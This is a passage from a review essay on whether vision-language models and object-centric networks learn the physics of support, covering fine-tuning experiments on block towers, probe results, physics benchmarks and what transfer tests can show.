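Schulze Buschoff and colleagues fine-tuned another version of the model on people's answers instead of the right answers. People were correct for only 63.5% of the training towers, but the model still became considerably better at judging the towers' real stability. It also did better on photographs than the version trained on right answers, and it agreed more with people about them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.31 compared with 0.10. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance given the two judges' accuracies,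 and 1 is complete agreement.

Surprisingly, worse labels gave better transfer. Perhaps the right answers for borderline towers depend on small offsets that a model can learn to measure only in one kind of computer-generated picture. People's answers may depend more on coarser features that are also visible in photographs, such as how far a tower leans. A model trained on those answers would then be less likely to learn the finer cues. The benefit did not extend to pyramids, where kappa was −0.01.

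### Four tasks with the same cubes

Children build towers as well as look at them, and trial and error might teach a model something that worked examples don't. The 2026 experiment with Qwen3-VL-8B, introduced in the first section, was designed to test this idea. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues made two sets of pictures. In one, the top cube of a tower is off-centre. In the other, the tower is neat and a loose cube lies on the floor beside it. Each version of the model trained on 10,000 pictures for one of four tasks:

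- Judge stability: say whether the tower with the off-centre top cube stands.
- Move the top cube: give one number for how far to move it sideways.
- Move the side cube: give one number for how far to move the loose cube sideways to centre it on the tower.
- Lift the side cube: give two numbers, one for the sideways move and one for the height.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the right answer. In reinforcement learning, it writes 16 answers for each picture and a program scores them. If the scores are $r_1$ to $r_{16}$, the training signal for answer $i$ is

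$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training makes answers with a positive signal more likely and answers with a negative signal less likely, so the model learns from its better attempts without being given the right answer.

A stability judgement scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. In the tasks that move a cube, the score depends on the distance $d$ between the cube's new position and the best position. A move scores $20e^{-d^2}$ if the resulting tower stands and $2e^{-d^2}-2$ if the attempt fails, so a perfect move scores 20 and an ordinary failure scores between −2 and 0. An answer that can't be parsed scores −1 in the stability task and −5 in the others. The lifting task has extra penalties for putting the cube inside the tower or under the floor.

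The table gives the average score after reinforcement learning, followed by the score after supervised fine-tuning.

| Trained to | Tested on judging stability (maximum 1) | Tested on moving top cube (maximum 20) | Tested on moving side cube (maximum 20) | Tested on lifting side cube (maximum 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge stability | 0.943 / 0.969 | 10.626 / 12.170 | −0.373 / −0.373 | −0.723 / −0.759 |
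| Move top cube | 0.788 / 0.624 | 19.999 / 20 | −0.152 / −0.256 | −0.535 / −0.582 |
| Move side cube | 0.503 / 0.596 | 0.042 / −0.06 | 19.998 / 20 | 3.738 / −5 |
| Lift side cube | −0.264 / 0.506 | 0.75 / −0.214 | 5.396 / 19.316 | 17.313 / 19.86 |

The study gives two different stability scores for the reinforcement-learning version trained to move the top cube. The text gives 0.624, the same score as for the other version trained to do this, but the main table and a table in the appendix both give 0.788, which is probably right.

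All the fine-tuned versions did well on their own task, but few did well on another. Moving the top cube and moving the side cube are nearly the same problem. Both use the same camera and require a sideways distance as the answer, and only the size of the move differs. Yet the versions that had learned to centre the top cube almost perfectly failed with the side cube. They may have learned which numbers go with small offsets without learning to extend this to larger ones, much as Kang and colleagues' generator failed at speeds outside its training range. They may also have learned to measure whichever cube was on top, which is already centred in the side-cube pictures and so would need no correction.

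If half the towers in the top-cube task already stand, a model that always answers 0, leaving the cube where it is, will score roughly 10. The stability-trained versions scored 10.626 and 12.170, at most a little better than doing nothing. The versions trained to move the side cube scored close to zero, much worse than doing nothing. Their training included only large moves, so they probably pushed slightly off-centre cubes off the tower.

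Reinforcement learning had no clear advantage over training on worked examples. Models trained with it transferred better from moving the top cube to judging stability, but much worse from lifting the side cube to moving it.

On photographs of real towers, the versions trained to judge stability scored about 60%, while those trained on the other three tasks scored between 31% and 57%. A model that guesses will get at least 60 out of 100 right about 3% of the time, so even the 60% score is only modest evidence that anything learned in training transferred to real photographs.

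### Unreadable answers

A low score on a new task can mean that the model answered in the wrong form. The reinforcement-learning version trained to lift the side cube averaged −0.264 on stability. The score can be negative because each correct answer gains a point and each unreadable answer loses one. The model gave unreadable answers for 5,770 of the 10,000 pictures and was right on about 74% of the rest, or about 3,130 pictures. The 74% may overstate how well it judges stability, because it may have given readable answers mainly for the easier pictures.

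The same version scored 5.396 on moving the side cube. It had trained to give two numbers and often still did so when the task called for one. Counting only legal answers raises its score to 12.772, which implies that about 58% of its answers were legal. That is still below the supervised version's 19.316. One would expect at least this kind of transfer, since the training task already included the sideways distance.

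The −5 for supervised fine-tuning in the last column of the table means that every answer was unreadable, presumably because the model gave one number instead of two. This score is also uninformative about physics. Each unreadable answer scores −5, so the small negative scores for moving the side cube after training on the top cube can't come from unreadable answers alone. Those versions mostly gave answers in the right form but put the cube in the wrong place.

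In their 2025 experiment, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No". This choice can greatly affect measured accuracy. In *Pixels to Principles*, Ballout, Jassim and Bruni (2025) asked the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 VL which way a ball was rolling in simple simulated videos. The model was right 99.4% of the time when they compared the probabilities of the possible answers, 52.5% when it answered freely, and 41.7% when it first described the video. The last two figures alone would have suggested that the model could hardly detect the direction of motion.

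### What a probe can read from the untrained model

A model that fails a task may still have the information it needs in its internal activations. To test this, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B at every layer. They used 600 pictures of towers with an off-centre top cube and tested each probe on pictures left out of its training. One kind of probe predicted whether the tower was stable, and the other estimated the top cube's offset.

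Both probes did well on the model before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning hardly changed their results. Without fine-tuning, however, the model itself answered the stability question much less accurately than the probe did. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has the necessary competence but doesn't convert it into performance.

They also say that the probe probably relied on the few pixels along the picture's centre line that can reveal stability, a cue that has little to do with physics. The camera and the size of the cubes never change, so a top cube that hangs over by more than half its width covers some spots that would otherwise show the background. A probe can succeed by checking whether the features for those spots match the background. This only requires the model to preserve the picture's layout, as any useful vision encoder must.

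The pixel explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. Training the same kind of probe directly on the pixels would show how well it can predict stability without the network's features. Lerer and colleagues' classifier on raw pixels did little better than chance, but their simulated towers were much more varied. If a probe on Qwen's features worked for towers that varied, and then for photographs without further training, that would be much better evidence that the network represents stability.

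Schulze Buschoff and colleagues also compared the parts of the picture the model attends to before and after fine-tuning, looking for signs of what it uses to make its judgments, but the attention maps were too noisy to show a difference.

Ballout and colleagues had earlier found a similar gap in accuracy between probes and the models' answers. They tested three families of open models, InternVL 2.5, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen 2.5 VL, on GRASP. Even the largest versions classified no more than about 54% of the physics videos correctly. Probes on the vision encoders reached 85.0% for the largest InternVL, 80.2% for the smallest LLaVA and 70.8% for the middle-sized Qwen. In all nine models, these probes did better than probes on the language model's last layer, even when the prompt described what counts as implausible for each physical concept. Ballout and colleagues conclude that the encoders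 capture physical plausibility but the language models fail to use it.

The conclusion is stronger than the probe results support. Ballout's probes are called linear but contain a hidden layer of 512 units, so they can compute part of the answer themselves. They were also trained on labelled videos of the same 16 scenes used to test them, whereas the language model had only its instructions. The vision features cluster strongly by scene, so a probe could learn a separate visual sign of the impossible outcome for each scene, such as a ball that ends up in the air.

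Before training a probe, Ballout and colleagues averaged all the features of a video into one list of numbers. If an encoder handles each frame separately, the average loses the order of events. Jassim and colleagues designed GRASP's tests to require the whole history of a video, so a probe that succeeds without the order is probably using a simpler cue. Garrido and colleagues' untrained networks also exploited visual cues in GRASP, so Ballout and colleagues' study needed a probe on an untrained encoder for comparison. On IntPhys 2, whose videos are more complex and more closely matched, all the probes were at chance.

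Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher (2026), in *Sophon*, report the same kind of gap for spatial questions about simple geometry. Their probes recovered the relevant information from the language models with 80% to 86% accuracy, while the models' answers were at chance. Brief fine-tuning with adapters then brought models of about 7 billion parameters to the overall accuracy of leading models. These results make it credible that a model can contain information but fail to use it in an answer. However, the questions concern spatial arrangement, not support, and a model that can report where a cube is still needs a rule for deciding whether it will fall.

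### Faster relearning, larger models and mixed tasks

The transfer table measures only how well a model does on a new task straight away, but a model that has learned something useful might also learn the new task faster. To test this, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues took versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that had been trained to move the top cube and gave them up to 100 steps of supervised training on stability. The original model needed 25 steps to reach 50%, while the versions trained with worked examples were already above 50% after five.

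Part of this head start came from knowing how to format an answer. After 100 steps, however, all of the original model's answers were readable, and it was still less accurate. By then, the versions that had earlier learned from worked examples scored 78% to 84%, and those that had learned by trial and error scored 59% to 75%. In the trial-and-error group, longer practice at moving the top cube tended to make later learning worse. The version with 2,000 steps of practice scored 74.9%, and the one with 10,000 scored only 58.8%.

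Learning to move the top cube had therefore taught this older model something useful for judging stability, even though the ordinary test showed no such transfer. The model most likely learned to measure the top cube's offset, which both tasks require in the same pictures. That ability is useful, but it falls short of knowledge of support. Giving the same 100 steps to a model that had first learned to name the top cube's colour would show how much of the benefit comes from familiarity with the pictures.

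Several changes to the training might have produced a more general rule, but none did so reliably:

- Larger and different models: a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL improved somewhat on stability after worked examples of moving the top cube, but not after reinforcement learning. Llama-3.2-11B and Gemma-3-12B did not transfer to other tasks either.
- Longer training: with up to 48,000 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost even the transfer it had shown from lifting the side cube to moving it.
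- Other settings: smaller adapters, room for written reasoning and leaving the vision encoder unchanged made no difference.
- Repeated steps: one version saw two earlier moves and their results before choosing a third. It learned this task but failed the single-picture version, and a model trained on single pictures failed the three-picture one.

The repeated-step experiment only partly tests learning from interaction, because the first two moves were supplied to the model and its input never showed what its own moves did to a tower. A child who puts a cup too near the edge of a table, by contrast, sees the result of that mistake.

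Schulze Buschoff and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B first to move the side cube, then to judge towers with an off-centre top cube. The model could still do both tasks afterwards, apart from some formatting errors. But it couldn't give the sideways distance for a top cube, even though it had practised giving sideways distances and had seen thousands of off-centre top cubes. With supervised training, the model lost most of its ability to do the first task when it learned the second, unless the team mixed examples of the two.

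Training on two tasks may not be enough for a model to generalize. In the 2025 study, versions trained on both towers and pyramids did somewhat better on photographs than versions trained on only one, although they still failed at some heights. Kang and colleagues' generator also handled new combinations of objects much better after training on 60 combinations than on six. No experiment with the cubes has used a similar variety of tasks.

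### Stacks that grow taller without becoming less stable

The towers in these experiments are made of cubes or similar blocks, whereas *From Diagnosis to Improvement* (Han, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used ShapeStacks, which has varied shapes and counterbalanced stacks. The study first tested models that had not been fine-tuned, using 888 stacks, each shown from several viewpoints. Nine open models scored 51% to 58%. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 56.0%, o4-mini 59.3% and o3 64.1%. Human experts scored 77.9%.

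Most models were more likely to answer "falls" for taller stacks. To test whether height itself caused this, Han and colleagues made two-cube stacks four or six cubes tall by repeating the cubes at the same horizontal positions. By the centre-of-mass rule, the added cubes don't change whether a stack stands.

Each model's bias score could range from about −0.76, for a model that never answers "stands", to 1, for one that nearly always does. InternVL3-14B went from 0.99 on two cubes to 0.62 on four and −0.35 on six. The other InternVL3 models and the Gemma models also shifted towards "falls", while the Qwen models showed no consistent trend. A model that used the physical relation correctly would not have changed its answers.

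Han and colleagues suspect that models learned from the real world that tall things are less stable. The models' written reasoning suggests another explanation. In it, the models often checked the objects one by one and answered "stands" only if none looked wrong, so poor measurement alone would produce more false alarms in taller stacks, as it could in people. The models also often misjudged how far one layer was out of line with the next. Some reasoned that a stack must be stable because it wasn't moving, although the prompt explained that the picture showed a single moment.

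Han and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They trained the fullest version first on 3,000 solutions written by o4-mini, then by reinforcement learning on the remaining 10,618 training stacks. Other versions skipped the written solutions, or trained on only some of the tower heights or on two-dimensional towers. The last column of the table shows accuracy on the support scenes of Physion, a set of simulated videos in which a force acts on a stack.

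| Training | All ShapeStacks | 4–6 objects | 2–3 objects | Flat towers | Physion support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2% | 58.0% | 53.1% | 51.0% | 50.4% |
| All heights, solutions first | 77.1% | 78.1% | 79.9% | 65.8% | 50.9% |
| All heights, no solutions | 74.5% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 52.0% | 50.0% |
| 4–6 objects | 60.6% | 67.8% | 57.3% | 67.0% | 49.3% |
| 2–3 objects | 67.7% | 68.3% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 50.7% |
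| Flat towers | 61.3% | 67.4% | 60.9% | 91.8% | 52.2% |

The fullest version came close to the human experts and did far better than o3. Part of its 77.1% score could come from detecting objects on curved surfaces, which is enough to identify many of the unstable stacks in ShapeStacks.

As in the 2025 experiment with Qwen2-VL, training on short stacks prepared the model for tall ones about as well as training on tall ones did. Short stacks are probably easier to learn from because fewer offsets affect the answer. Training on flat towers also helped with stacks of four to six objects, so the model had learned something that still applied when the towers looked very different. But a crude rule about how far objects stick out could easily score the roughly 66% that most versions reached on flat towers. The written solutions also helped on flat towers. Without them, the version trained on all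 heights scored 52.0% there, although it did nearly as well on ShapeStacks as it did with them.

No version did much better than chance on Physion. Han and colleagues describe this as a failure to apply knowledge of static stacks to moving ones. But the scenes also look different, and the task includes predicting the effect of a push, so a model could correctly judge whether a stack at rest is balanced and still fail.

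### Commercial models and support

All of these fine-tuning results come from open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Researchers have tested larger commercial models by asking them questions, without fine-tuning or probes. The most relevant results are for models from early 2026, which their developers have since replaced.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ViSTR-Bench*, filmed 117 videos in which someone removes a block from a Jenga tower. The model receives each video cut off before the outcome and predicts whether the tower will stay up. In a related task with 83 videos, it predicts whether removing one stick from a pile will disturb the others. Both tasks resemble the pyramid task. The table compares the models with a baseline that always gives the more common answer for each task.

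| | Jenga tower | Pile of sticks |
|---|---|---|
| People | 94.4% | 98.8% |
| More common answer every time | 65.0% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 67.5% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.8% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.7% | 47.0% |

GPT-5.4 has the best Jenga score in the benchmark, 67.5%, but it judged only three more videos correctly than the 65% baseline of always giving the more common answer. Eleven open models scored exactly 35.0%, the score a model would get by always giving the less common answer. Without the baseline, a reader could mistake 65% for a modest ability to judge support and 35% for a systematic error, although a model with no such ability could get either score by repeating one answer.

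Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.6% on the Jenga task when Li and colleagues gave it only the text of the question and 42.7% when they added the video, so seeing the tower apparently didn't help. A hand-written list of steps for analysing the video raised its score to 58.1%, still below the baseline. These results don't show whether the models lack knowledge of the physics or fail to see small movements. GPT-5.4 and Claude received only 16 frames of each video, which could easily leave out a slight wobble.

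Ballout and colleagues tested the largest InternVL 2.5, an open model with 78 billion parameters, on an easier support task without fine-tuning it. It scored 97.7% on GRASP's gravity and support scene when it described the video first. In the impossible version of this scene, an object hangs in mid-air, so a model can pass just by noticing the gap beneath it, as V-JEPA could on the same benchmark's support test.

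*How Far Are Vision-Language Models from Constructing the Real World?* (2026) tests support through construction. Models receive pictures of a house and specify its structural parts one after another. Gemini made fewer errors than GPT-5 and Claude in stability and in connecting parts so that their weight reaches the ground, but its measurements were about as inaccurate as theirs. A model could connect the parts correctly by making each one touch something below it, which is close to the contact rule of the youngest infants. Including a beam that touches its support but has most of its weight beyond the edge would test whether models use more than this rule.

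## Models given separate objects or exact physical states

A network that judges a tower from an image must locate the blocks before it can judge their balance, and it may detect a block's colour more easily than its position. Researchers have tried two ways to make locating the blocks easier. Object-centric models still start from images, but they store each object in a separate list of numbers. In the experiments below, graph networks receive the objects' exact positions and speeds from the simulator that made the scene, instead of an image. Neither change removes every shortcut, because a model can misuse positions as well as colours.

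### Dividing a picture among slots

Most recent object-centric models use slot attention, which *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes as a competition. The model has a fixed number of slots, each a list of numbers. Over several rounds, the slots compete for the features of the picture, so that each slot ends up describing a different part of it without anyone having to label the objects.

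*Slot-JEPA* (2026) warns that learned slots are not guaranteed to correspond to physical objects, and one model discussed below put a robot arm and its shadow in the same slot. Slots also usually keep colour, since training requires them to hold enough information to rebuild the picture or its features. A model can therefore still learn the shortcut that red objects stay up.

### One step of message passing

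A graph network represents a scene as nodes joined by edges. Suppose that each node is a cube, that its state $v_i$ contains its position, speed and size, and that an edge joins any two cubes that touch. In one step of message passing, the network computes a message along every edge and then updates every node:

$$m_{ji} = f(v_j, v_i), \qquad v_i' = g\Big(v_i, \sum_{j \in N(i)} m_{ji}\Big)$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of cubes that touch cube $i$. Training adjusts the functions $f$ and $g$, which are the same for all edges and all nodes. Colour isn't part of $v_i$, so repainting the cubes changes neither the network's input nor its answer. Such a network will pass any recolouring test, even before training, so passing doesn't show whether it has learned any physics.

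Contact differs because messages travel only between cubes that touch. In the unstable tower from the first section, the base is at 0, the middle cube at 0.4 and the top cube at 0.8. After one step, the middle cube has a message from each of its neighbours, which $f$ and $g$ could combine in several ways.

| Rule that $f$ and $g$ have learned | Calculation at the middle cube | Answer |
|---|---|---|
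| Contact | A message arrives from below | Stands |
| Overlap | 0.4 − 0 = 0.4, less than 0.5 | Stands |
| Centre of mass | (0.4 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.6, more than 0.5 | Falls |

All three rules use only true positions and contacts, so leaving out colour doesn't keep a model from learning the two wrong ones. Only training examples on which the rules give different answers would do that. The contact rule is the easiest of the three to compute.

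Taller towers are also harder because information about the top cube moves down only one contact per step. In a tower of $n$ cubes, it takes $n-2$ steps to reach the cube above the base, where the network checks the lowest joint. A network that takes fewer steps has to judge that joint by a cruder rule.

### Physion

The support scenes on which Han and colleagues' fine-tuned models failed come from *Physion* (Bear, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark with eight kinds of simulated scene: dominoes, support, collisions, containment, falling objects, linked objects, rolling and draped cloth. The question for every video is whether a red object will touch a yellow one before everything comes to rest. In the support scenes the answer indicates whether a stack fell, and in the containment scenes whether a container held its contents. Colours, textures, backgrounds and camera positions vary without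 affecting the outcome.

People and image-based models saw the first 1.5 seconds of each video. Each scenario had 150 test videos, half of them ending in contact, and was judged by 100 people. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column is a plain average over the eight scenarios.

| Judge | Input and design | Support | Containment | Falling | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
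| SVG | Images, no separate objects | 59.6 | 56.0 | 53.3 | 55.9 |
| OP3 | Images, object codes learned without labels | 51.6 | 49.9 | 52.6 | 52.0 |
| CSWM | Images, object codes learned without labels | 69.1 | 55.7 | 57.7 | 57.9 |
| RPIN | Images, trained with labelled object positions | 62.0 | 60.1 | 55.1 | 60.7 |
| VGG | Images, pretrained on ImageNet | 67.5 | 64.3 | 60.3 | 62.1 |
| DeiT | Images, pretrained on ImageNet | 68.7 | 66.9 | 61.4 | 64.1 |
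| GNS | Graph network with exact states | 69.5 | 65.2 | 70.8 | 70.3 |
| DPI | Graph network with exact states | 62.6 | 71.1 | 75.5 | 70.7 |
| People | Images | 76.3 | 76.7 | 74.4 | 74.8 |

Bear and colleagues conclude that object-centric models generally do better than other image models. Two of the three object-centric models beat SVG, but both pretrained networks, which have no separate objects, beat all three on average. Pretraining on a large collection of photographs apparently helped more than dividing the scene into objects, although the models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be conclusive.

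Their other main conclusion is that the hard part is extracting the physical state from the image. That fits the scenes with falling objects, where DPI matched people when given exact states, and the collision scenes, where DPI scored 85.0% and people scored 80.9%. It doesn't fit the support scenes, where GNS, given every exact position, scored less than one point above CSWM and DeiT and about seven points below people, who had only the video. Something other than vision must limit the graph networks there.

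Part of the problem is poor transfer between scenarios. DPI did poorly on three scenarios, including support, unless its training had included them. The uncertainty range for its support score is 47.7% to 71.1%, and the score probably averages several training regimes, at least one of which left out the stacks. Training on collisions and rolling objects didn't enable DPI to predict which stacks would fall, and colour can't have been the reason.

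Accumulated error also plays a part. These graph networks cover each object with particles, connect particles that are close together, and predict every particle's motion one time step at a time. DPI also has a node for each whole object, so that the effect of a push at one end can reach the other quickly. In long predictions by GNS, small errors add up until objects lose their shape, and sometimes all the particles scatter and float in mid-air. A network can evidently do well on many scenes with falling objects without a fixed rule that unsupported things fall.

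Bear and colleagues raise the possibility that the image models learned shortcuts. They trained a simple classifier to answer the contact question from each model's features for the opening seconds of the video. Adding the features that the model predicted for the rest of the video made no difference, so the predictions contained nothing useful beyond what was in the opening seconds. The models may have picked up real information about position and shape from those seconds, or merely a cue that correlated with the outcome. The classifier did better with features from the complete video, which suggests that the features can indicate contact once it has happened.

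### PLATO and the objection to masks

*Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Luis Piloto, Ari Weinstein, Peter Battaglia and Matthew Botvinick, 2022) tests the use of separate objects more directly, with a model called PLATO. For each frame of a simulated video, PLATO receives the image and a mask marking each object's pixels. It encodes each masked object separately and predicts the next codes from the earlier ones, accounting for how objects affect each other.

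Piloto and colleagues compared PLATO's surprise at possible and impossible events in five tests, which covered whether objects persist, move continuously, are solid, keep their features and keep their direction of motion. Its surprise was higher for the impossible events in all five. Comparison models that used one code for the whole scene did much worse. PLATO also succeeded, without further training, on another team's videos with objects it had never seen. Because its codes have to describe what each object looks like, this tested transfer to new appearances, which recolouring the cubes would not do for a graph network. None of the five tests covers balance on a support.

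The masks supply part of what PLATO was supposed to learn, since they show how many objects are visible and where each one ends, which an infant has to work out. Some of PLATO's advantage may therefore come from this information rather than from storing objects separately. But the masks don't show that a hidden ball still exists or that a solid one can't pass through a wall, so PLATO did have to learn something about physics.

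How much an object mask reveals depends on the physical relation. For a tower of uniform blocks, masks provide nearly everything a model needs to judge support except the physical rule, but they don't show whether a ball is inside a cup or behind it.

How finely a mask follows an object's edge also matters. *Modeling the Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning* (Gizdov, Procopio and colleagues, 2026) used data from 178 people who predicted when a moving shape would hit another that had disappeared from view. At the same true collision time, people responded about 31 milliseconds earlier when the shape was heading into a hollow, as if they had partly filled the hollow in. Gizdov and colleagues then trained networks to outline such shapes and calculated collision times from the outlines and the true speeds. The networks matched people best partway through training, since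 earlier outlines were too coarse and later ones too exact.

This means a perfect mask from a simulator is a poor stand-in for whatever people use in this task, even though exact outlines give more accurate collision times than rough ones. A rough outline that works for collisions could be useless for containment, because a cup with its hollow filled in can't hold anything.

### Familiar puzzles and new ones

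If giving a model separate objects helped it learn the physical relation, the benefit should be greatest on new kinds of problem. *On the Learning Mechanisms in Physical Reasoning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested this on puzzles from PHYRE, the simulator that Kang and colleagues used for their falling objects. The player places a red ball so that, for example, a green object ends up touching a blue one. RPIN, the model from Physion, learned from object positions and masks and predicted how the scene would unfold. A standard image classifier received only the opening picture and learned to predict whether the placement would work.

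On a scale where 100 means solving every puzzle at the first attempt, RPIN scored 85.5 and the classifier 84.2 on new puzzles of the types they were trained on. On types that neither was trained on, RPIN scored 50.9 and the classifier 56.3, so the extra information about objects had not produced a more general rule.

Li and colleagues gave a video classifier eight frames of the actual motion, one second apart, and its score rose to about 95 on both kinds of puzzle. They take this as the upper limit for models that predict motion. But those frames will often show whether the puzzle was solved, so the classifier may have needed very little physical reasoning.

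In *Phy-Q as a Measure for Physical Reasoning Intelligence*, Xue, Pinto and colleagues (2021) found a steeper drop in a version of the video game Angry Birds, in which the player shoots birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. They designed 75 level types, called templates, in 15 groups. The player can solve every template in a group with the same rule, such as making a block fall onto the pig or hitting the spot that holds a structure up. A program made 100 levels from each template by moving the objects and adding distracting ones.

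Xue and colleagues compared three past winners of an Angry Birds competition, whose developers had written their rules by hand, with four agents that learned by trial and error. One of the handwritten rules is to aim at blocks that support heavy objects. Two of the learning agents received screenshots, and the other two received a symbolic list with the outline of every object. One agent of each kind also had a module designed to compare objects with one another.

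| Agents | New levels, familiar templates | New templates, same rule |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from symbolic lists | About 33% | 12% and 14% |
| Learning from screenshots | About 24% | 9% and 10% |
| Hand-written winners | 14% to 15% | Almost twice the learning agents' rate |

The learning agents scored higher with symbolic input, but with either kind of input they kept only about 40% of their success when the template changed. People passed almost every level within five attempts.

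Xue and colleagues see this as further evidence that such agents exploit accidental patterns. Their result fits this view, but they didn't test which patterns the agents used. The symbolic lists also include each object's colours, so colour could still have misled the agents that received them. Removing colour might also have hurt performance, because an agent probably needs it to tell wood from stone.

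The hand-written agents' lead is also less clear than it looks in the table. In two of the 15 groups, an agent can succeed by shooting straight at the pig, which the hand-written agents do well. Xue and colleagues leave these groups out of their overall score, on which random play gets 0 and the average person gets 100. All the programs scored far closer to random play than to people. The best hand-written agent scored 14, and the weakest of the three winners scored 7, below two of the learning agents.

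### Object slots in 2025 and 2026

Newer models form slots from the features of large pretrained vision networks, so they no longer need masks. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) tested how well such a model copes with changes in appearance. In their main task, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The model predicts the results of possible pushes, and a planner uses these predictions to choose a push. They trained the model on a single set of colours, sizes and shapes.

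The planner was most robust to changes in the objects' colour or size when it used slots. A model that used the pretrained features directly, without slots, did nearly as well. A model that learned its own features from scratch and represented the whole picture with a single code did very badly. Nazirjonov and colleagues conclude that the pretrained features are probably the main source of the robustness, which agrees with the strong performance of pretrained networks in Physion.

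Every model, with or without slots, failed when the objects changed shape. A square block turns differently from a T-shaped one when pushed, so this wasn't a failure to see past appearance. The models were trained on only one block shape, so they couldn't learn how the effect of a push depends on shape.

The same experiments revealed a probable shortcut in an object-centric model. Causal-JEPA is trained to fill in hidden slots from the others, which is meant to teach it how objects affect each other. With poorly separated slots, this training raised planning success from 73.3% to 85.3%, but only if the model received direct readings of the agent's position. Without the readings, hiding one slot during training lowered success from 74.7% to 52.0%. Nazirjonov and colleagues suspect that the model relied on the readings and learned little about interactions between the objects it could see.

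The model in *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* (Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues, 2025) describes each object by separate numbers for position, depth, size, transparency and appearance. The researchers trained it on scenes where a robot arm lifts an object, using seven of the nine combinations of three colours and three shapes. They held back the other two, as Kang and colleagues did with their blue balls and red squares.

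The model's predicted pictures were about as good on the two new combinations as on the familiar ones. The same was true of DreamerV3, which has no separate objects, so the result doesn't show that object codes help. The test was also much less demanding than Kang's. At least two of the three colours had appeared with more than one shape, and the scores were calculated over whole pictures, so one wrongly shaped object may have had little effect on them.

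A controller that learned from the object codes could reach the object but struggled to grasp and lift it, and it performed worse than one based on DreamerV3. Ferraro and colleagues tracked the codes around 39 moments when the arm touched an object. The codes for the object's position, size and appearance began to shift up to ten frames before contact, when the arm was close. The researchers suspect that this drift disrupted the controller.

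Such drift would be a serious weakness in a model that judged support, because a small error in a cube's position code could turn a stable tower into an unstable one.

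## What a failed or a passed transfer test shows

A model can fail a transfer test even if it has learned the physical relation, because a model with a perfect rule for balance would still misjudge towers if it measured the blocks' positions badly. Yet researchers often take a failed test as evidence that the model never learned the relation. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, for example, took their fine-tuned models' poor results on related cube tasks as a sign that the models had learned shortcuts specific to each task.

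Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. A model that has learned the physical relation keeps giving right answers when a change leaves the relation as it was.
2. This change left the relation as it was.
3. This model stopped giving right answers.
4. So this model has not learned the relation.

The conclusion follows if the three claims above it are true, but each of them can be false.

### Other reasons for a failure

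A transfer test may change more than its designers intended. The irregular wooden cubes that Lerer and colleagues photographed, for instance, slightly changed the towers' physics as well as their appearance. On Wenke and colleagues' grid, recolouring left the relation intact but hid which cell was the trap.

The claim that a model with the right rule keeps giving right answers is the weakest of the three. To judge a tower, a model has to find the blocks, measure where they are, apply a rule and report the result, and a new appearance can disrupt any of these steps. Suppose a model has the centre-of-mass rule but can find the blocks in only 20% of photographs, and guesses for the rest. It will be right about 0.2 + 0.8/2 = 60% of the time, which is what Qwen3-VL-8B scored on photographs after training on stability. Asking Qwen3-VL-8B how far each block sticks out in the same photographs would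 help to show whether it lacks the rule or fails to find the blocks. If it measured these distances well and still misjudged the towers, poor recognition would not be the reason.

The answer format can also cause a failure, as it did for the version of Qwen3-VL-8B that gave unreadable answers to more than half of the stability questions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from another field, in which a language model may fail to answer a question about someone's false belief in the required form but still assign the correct continuation a higher probability than the wrong one. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failure always means the ability is missing.

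A changed scene can make a model follow a rule that it doesn't normally use. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. The strings labelled correct had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and were properly nested. The other strings met neither condition. A network could succeed by counting or by checking the nesting, and all 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind.

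The team then tested the networks on 1,000 conflict items, which had equal numbers of each parenthesis but faulty nesting. Most networks behaved as if they followed one rule or the other. A small group accepted any string that began with an opening parenthesis. That rule is right for only 75% of the training strings, so these networks can't have relied on it to classify those strings. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. The conflict items show how these networks treat unusual strings, but not how they classify ordinary ones.

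### Passed tests and surviving cues

If a model passes a test in which colour no longer indicates the answer, we can reasonably conclude that it doesn't rely on colour. But passing doesn't show that the model has learned the physical relation, because another cue may have survived the change. After Hauser recoloured the cloths, the tamarins could still see which food touched one, and Aulet and colleagues' scrambled towers still contained most of their edges.

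Models can rely on several cues at once. *MiMu* (2025) studies image classifiers trained on photographs with informative backgrounds and added watermarks, and distinguishes strong shortcuts from weak ones that the same model also uses. If a transfer test removes only the strong shortcut, the model may still score reasonably well by using the weak ones.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) includes a simple task in which a model must say whether two marked points lie exactly opposite each other on the same ring. An easier rule, checking only whether the points are connected, gives the right answer on all the training data. A model that learned this rule would still pass a test that only renames the points, but it would fail on connected points that are not opposite.

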